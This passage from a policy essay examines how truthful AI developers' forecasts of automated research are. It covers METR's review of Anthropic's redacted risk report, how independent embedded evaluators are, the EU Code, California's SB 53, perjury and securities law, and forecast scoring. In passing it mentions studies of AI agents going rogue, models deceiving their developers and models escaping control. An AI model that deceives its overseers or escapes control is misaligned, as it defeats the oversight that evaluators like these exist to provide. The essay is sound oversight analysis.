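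Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern, especially for anyone who wants AI to slow down, since other companies could learn from how one doubled its pace. But Anthropic alone decided which details to redact for this reason, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. How much companies redact also seems to depend on the subject. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether AI agents could go rogue inside four companies, METR reported that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the cases it flagged.

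Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A committee could then read the full assessment in private, which would meet the company's stated objection to publishing it.

Without the evidence, the public has to rely on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. That is still an improvement, because METR does not sell shares to investors. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team also had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not just confirming what it already believed.

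### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

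In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The public wording was therefore accurate according to Anthropic's best estimate. But readers could not tell whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

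No outside check could have caught this, because the private version never left Anthropic except to reach its evaluators.

### Who chooses the inspectors

Most of METR's eleven weeks came before the arrangement that Amodei had promised in September as part of his plan for pacing. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff got company hardware, desks and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic also gave up any veto over publishing the risk analysis. It had held a veto over an earlier, lighter study, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), for which METR saw only the report itself. But the November redactions show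 that a developer without a veto can still withhold the evidence.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering four organisations. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. The restriction on publishing what employees say is a particular problem for testing forecasts, because much of what a company's researchers expect is unwritten.

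In both cases, the developer chooses its evaluators and can end the arrangement. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts free use of their models. One member of its Anthropic team had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

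Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR grew out of an organisation that received money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR also recently received $10 million through a RAND programme that the foundation supported, though Gyges admits there is no proof that the foundation meant the money for METR. Gyges also objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place in banks, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

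METR's findings are some evidence that it is independent. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion on automated research, and in November it criticised the August report. But METR's good conduct doesn't fix the arrangement, because another developer could pick a more agreeable evaluator.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports an experiment that tested a remedy for this problem with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had been hiring and paying their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and had others recheck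 a sample of their readings. Their reports became much more truthful, and the factories polluted less. Random assignment would be harder in AI, which has far fewer qualified evaluators and no agreed instrument for rechecking their results, but a common fund and a government role in choosing evaluators would be no harder to set up.

### Europe asks for an estimate

Most laws on truthfulness apply only to forecasts that a company chooses to make. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to make a forecast. Under its safety chapter, a developer defines tiers of risk for its models, including at least one that none of its models has reached. It must then estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model beyond the highest tier it has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions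 and uncertainties.

This is nearly the testable forecast described at the start of this reference, with a capability, a date and a basis. The Code's main weakness is that developers write their own tiers and can make them vague. The Code also accepts wide date ranges, such as "2027 to 2035", which would be hard to prove wrong.

Signing the Code is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that refuse, as Meta did, must show this another way. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework but have to publish only a summary, and only if doing so would help to assess or reduce the risk. Officials in Brussels can therefore compare a company's private estimate with its speeches, which the public mostly can't do. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is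 higher, for breaking the Act or for supplying misleading information in answer to a formal request.

### California bans misleading statements about catastrophe

SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, such as through a biological weapon or a model that escapes control.

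A company could in principle break California's ban by inventing a danger as well as by hiding one. But the ban exempts any statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances, even if it turns out to be wrong. This exemption would probably have protected Anthropic's August wording, given how many researchers agreed with it. It does not protect an executive who sincerely believes something unreasonable, so the ban is stricter than the rules for statements to Congress.

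The rule's reach is narrow. A forecast that powerful AI will arrive in 2027 is not a statement about catastrophic risk, and a claim about models nobody has trained yet may not be about the developer's "frontier models". The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that line, so a misleading statement about the danger of one of them might not break the rule. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.001% of the combined yearly revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July.

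### Why a sincere opinion to Congress escapes

A witness who lies to Congress risks prosecution under two federal statutes. The perjury law covers testimony under oath that the witness "does not believe to be true". The false statements law also covers unsworn statements, if the speaker knowingly and wilfully says something materially false, and carries up to five years in prison. For Congress, it applies only to documents that the law requires people to submit and to committee investigations or reviews, so it may not cover a hearing held only to collect opinions on a bill. That limit doesn't apply to statements made to the executive branch, which received Anthropic's letter of March 2025.

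Both statutes depend on what the speaker believed. "I expect powerful AI by 2027" describes the speaker's own belief, so it is false only if the speaker expects something else. Prosecutors usually bring cases over statements about past facts. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to making false statements to Congress about, among other things, when talks over a Trump tower in Moscow had ended, and documents could establish that date. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury even if the witness meant it to mislead. A forecast that something "could emerge as soon as" a given date is true for almost any date.

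A forecast is more open to a charge of falsehood when a witness presents it as the company's expectation. When Clark told LaHood that the end of 2026 "is when we expect" transformative technology, he was describing his company's expectation as well as his own. If a company's internal forecasts centred on 2030 and its witness knew this, "we expect 2026" would be a false statement of fact. Nothing suggests that this happened at Anthropic. A senator who asks "What date does your company use for its own planning?" will get an answer that could be checked against company documents, which is more useful than another opinion.

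### What investors can sue over

The strictest duties apply when a company sells shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect, or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone.

The Supreme Court decided how this applies to opinions in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had written that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion, if the opinion contained a false fact, or if the company misled investors by leaving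 out facts about the basis for the opinion. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. She added that leaving out a few contrary facts is not enough to make a company liable, because investors don't expect every known fact to support an opinion.

In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour that protects established companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if they label the statements as such and add meaningful warnings. It excludes initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposes such an offering. Courts may still decide that specific warnings beside a forecast in an initial offering kept it from misleading anyone. The cover page of Anthropic's prospectus carries the usual notice that the Securities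 and Exchange Commission has not judged whether the document is accurate, so a forecast's appearance in an official filing does not mean it has been checked.

### One sentence under several duties

In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met its acceleration threshold based on its expectations and overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It did not give a date, a number or the names of the models it expected. The policy allows this because the threshold applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling. This is a sensible rule because benchmark scores lag behind the research.

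The sentence is worded as a present fact but depends on a forecast, and each law would treat it differently. Under *Omnicare*, a court would ask what Anthropic knew when it made the determination. If most of its internal forecasts had contradicted the determination and the company had left this out, investors who lost money could have a case. They could also demand the forecasts that METR saw but could not describe, because information withheld from a published report as confidential may still have to be disclosed in a lawsuit. Once Anthropic's shares are trading, it could make the same forecast in an annual report with much less risk, since the safe harbour would apply.

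In California, a misleading account of the threshold could bring a penalty if the threshold is part of the framework that Anthropic publishes under SB 53. In Brussels, the AI Office could check whether Anthropic had treated automated research as a risk tier and, if so, what date it had estimated. To convict an executive for repeating the sentence to a Senate committee, prosecutors would have to show that the executive did not believe it.

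Securities law may already have made the company more candid. Zinner compared successive versions of the filing and found that on October 26, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility, as a federal appeals court did in a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet. That may be why Anthropic added the admission, which is more useful to a regulator than most of what executives have told Congress about acceleration.

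| Regime | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | A gap between a company's private and public figures | Anything the company withholds or redacts |
| EU Code of Practice | A missing or unexplained estimate | Wide ranges and vague tiers |
| California's SB 53 | Unreasonable claims about catastrophic risk | Forecasts of dates, and smaller models |
| False statements to Congress | A date the witness doesn't believe | Sincere exaggeration and literally true hedges |
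| Securities law | An opinion that hides contrary facts | Essays, speeches and excessive warnings |

Securities law in effect does not cover excessive warnings, because investors sue when they lose money. A company that exaggerates the danger of its products in a prospectus has, if anything, protected itself against a lawsuit. Critics such as Sacks accuse Anthropic of this kind of exaggeration, and in practice only SB 53 comes close to covering it. A stronger rule would pose little risk to people who are sincerely pessimistic, but if prosecutors could charge people with excessive alarm, they might also deter warnings that officials need.

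### Recording and scoring forecasts

Scoring forecasts avoids that problem because it exposes exaggeration without making it illegal. A legislature could require every frontier developer to answer the same short list of questions twice a year, giving a probability and a date. An outside body would write the questions and set the criteria for resolving them, so that no company could define its own success as OpenAI did with its research intern. One question could be the restated forecast about AI systems designing a leading model by the end of 2028. Evaluators embedded in the companies could resolve questions that depend on private data.

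The list would have to stay the same from one round to the next. Whenever a company changed a number, the register would show the old number, the new one and the reason. Anthropic's seven wordings of one date would have appeared as seven entries on a single page, and lawmakers would have had a figure for p, the chance of early arrival, instead of guessing it from the word "could".

A probability reveals much less than the research behind it. Companies would still object that their forecasts are secret, so the government could hold each answer for a year before publishing it. The EU is closest to such a system, since the AI Office already receives estimates from the companies that signed the Code. Publishing them after a delay would require the companies' agreement or a change in the rules, but no new forecasting.

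Regular scores would also expose a company that inflated its numbers. Suppose a developer gives a 70% probability on each of ten unrelated questions when it privately believes 30%. If its private beliefs are accurate, about three of the ten events will happen. If 70% were the correct probability, three or fewer would happen only about 1% of the time, so the developer would find it hard to blame bad luck. Ten questions that all depend on the same trend would provide much weaker evidence, because one surprise could make all the forecasts wrong.

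The government should publish the scores but not award a prize for the best one. Forecasters who care only about finishing first have reason to gamble on extreme numbers, because an extreme forecast that turns out right scores higher than a careful one. Developers would also need protection from lawsuits over forecasts that merely turn out wrong, or their lawyers would insist on uninformative forecasts, such as 50% for every question. That protection should not cover a company whose filed forecast conflicts with its own planning documents.

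A forecast can also change what it predicts. If a developer gives an event a 60% chance and Congress responds by limiting training runs, the event may not happen, and the developer will look alarmist. Asking developers for two probabilities, one assuming no new limits and one assuming a specified law, would partly solve this problem. Only one can be scored, but the difference between them is the developer's estimate of the law's effect. That estimate is close to e in the earlier formula, the share of the harm that a rule prevents, which developers have hardly ever quantified so far.
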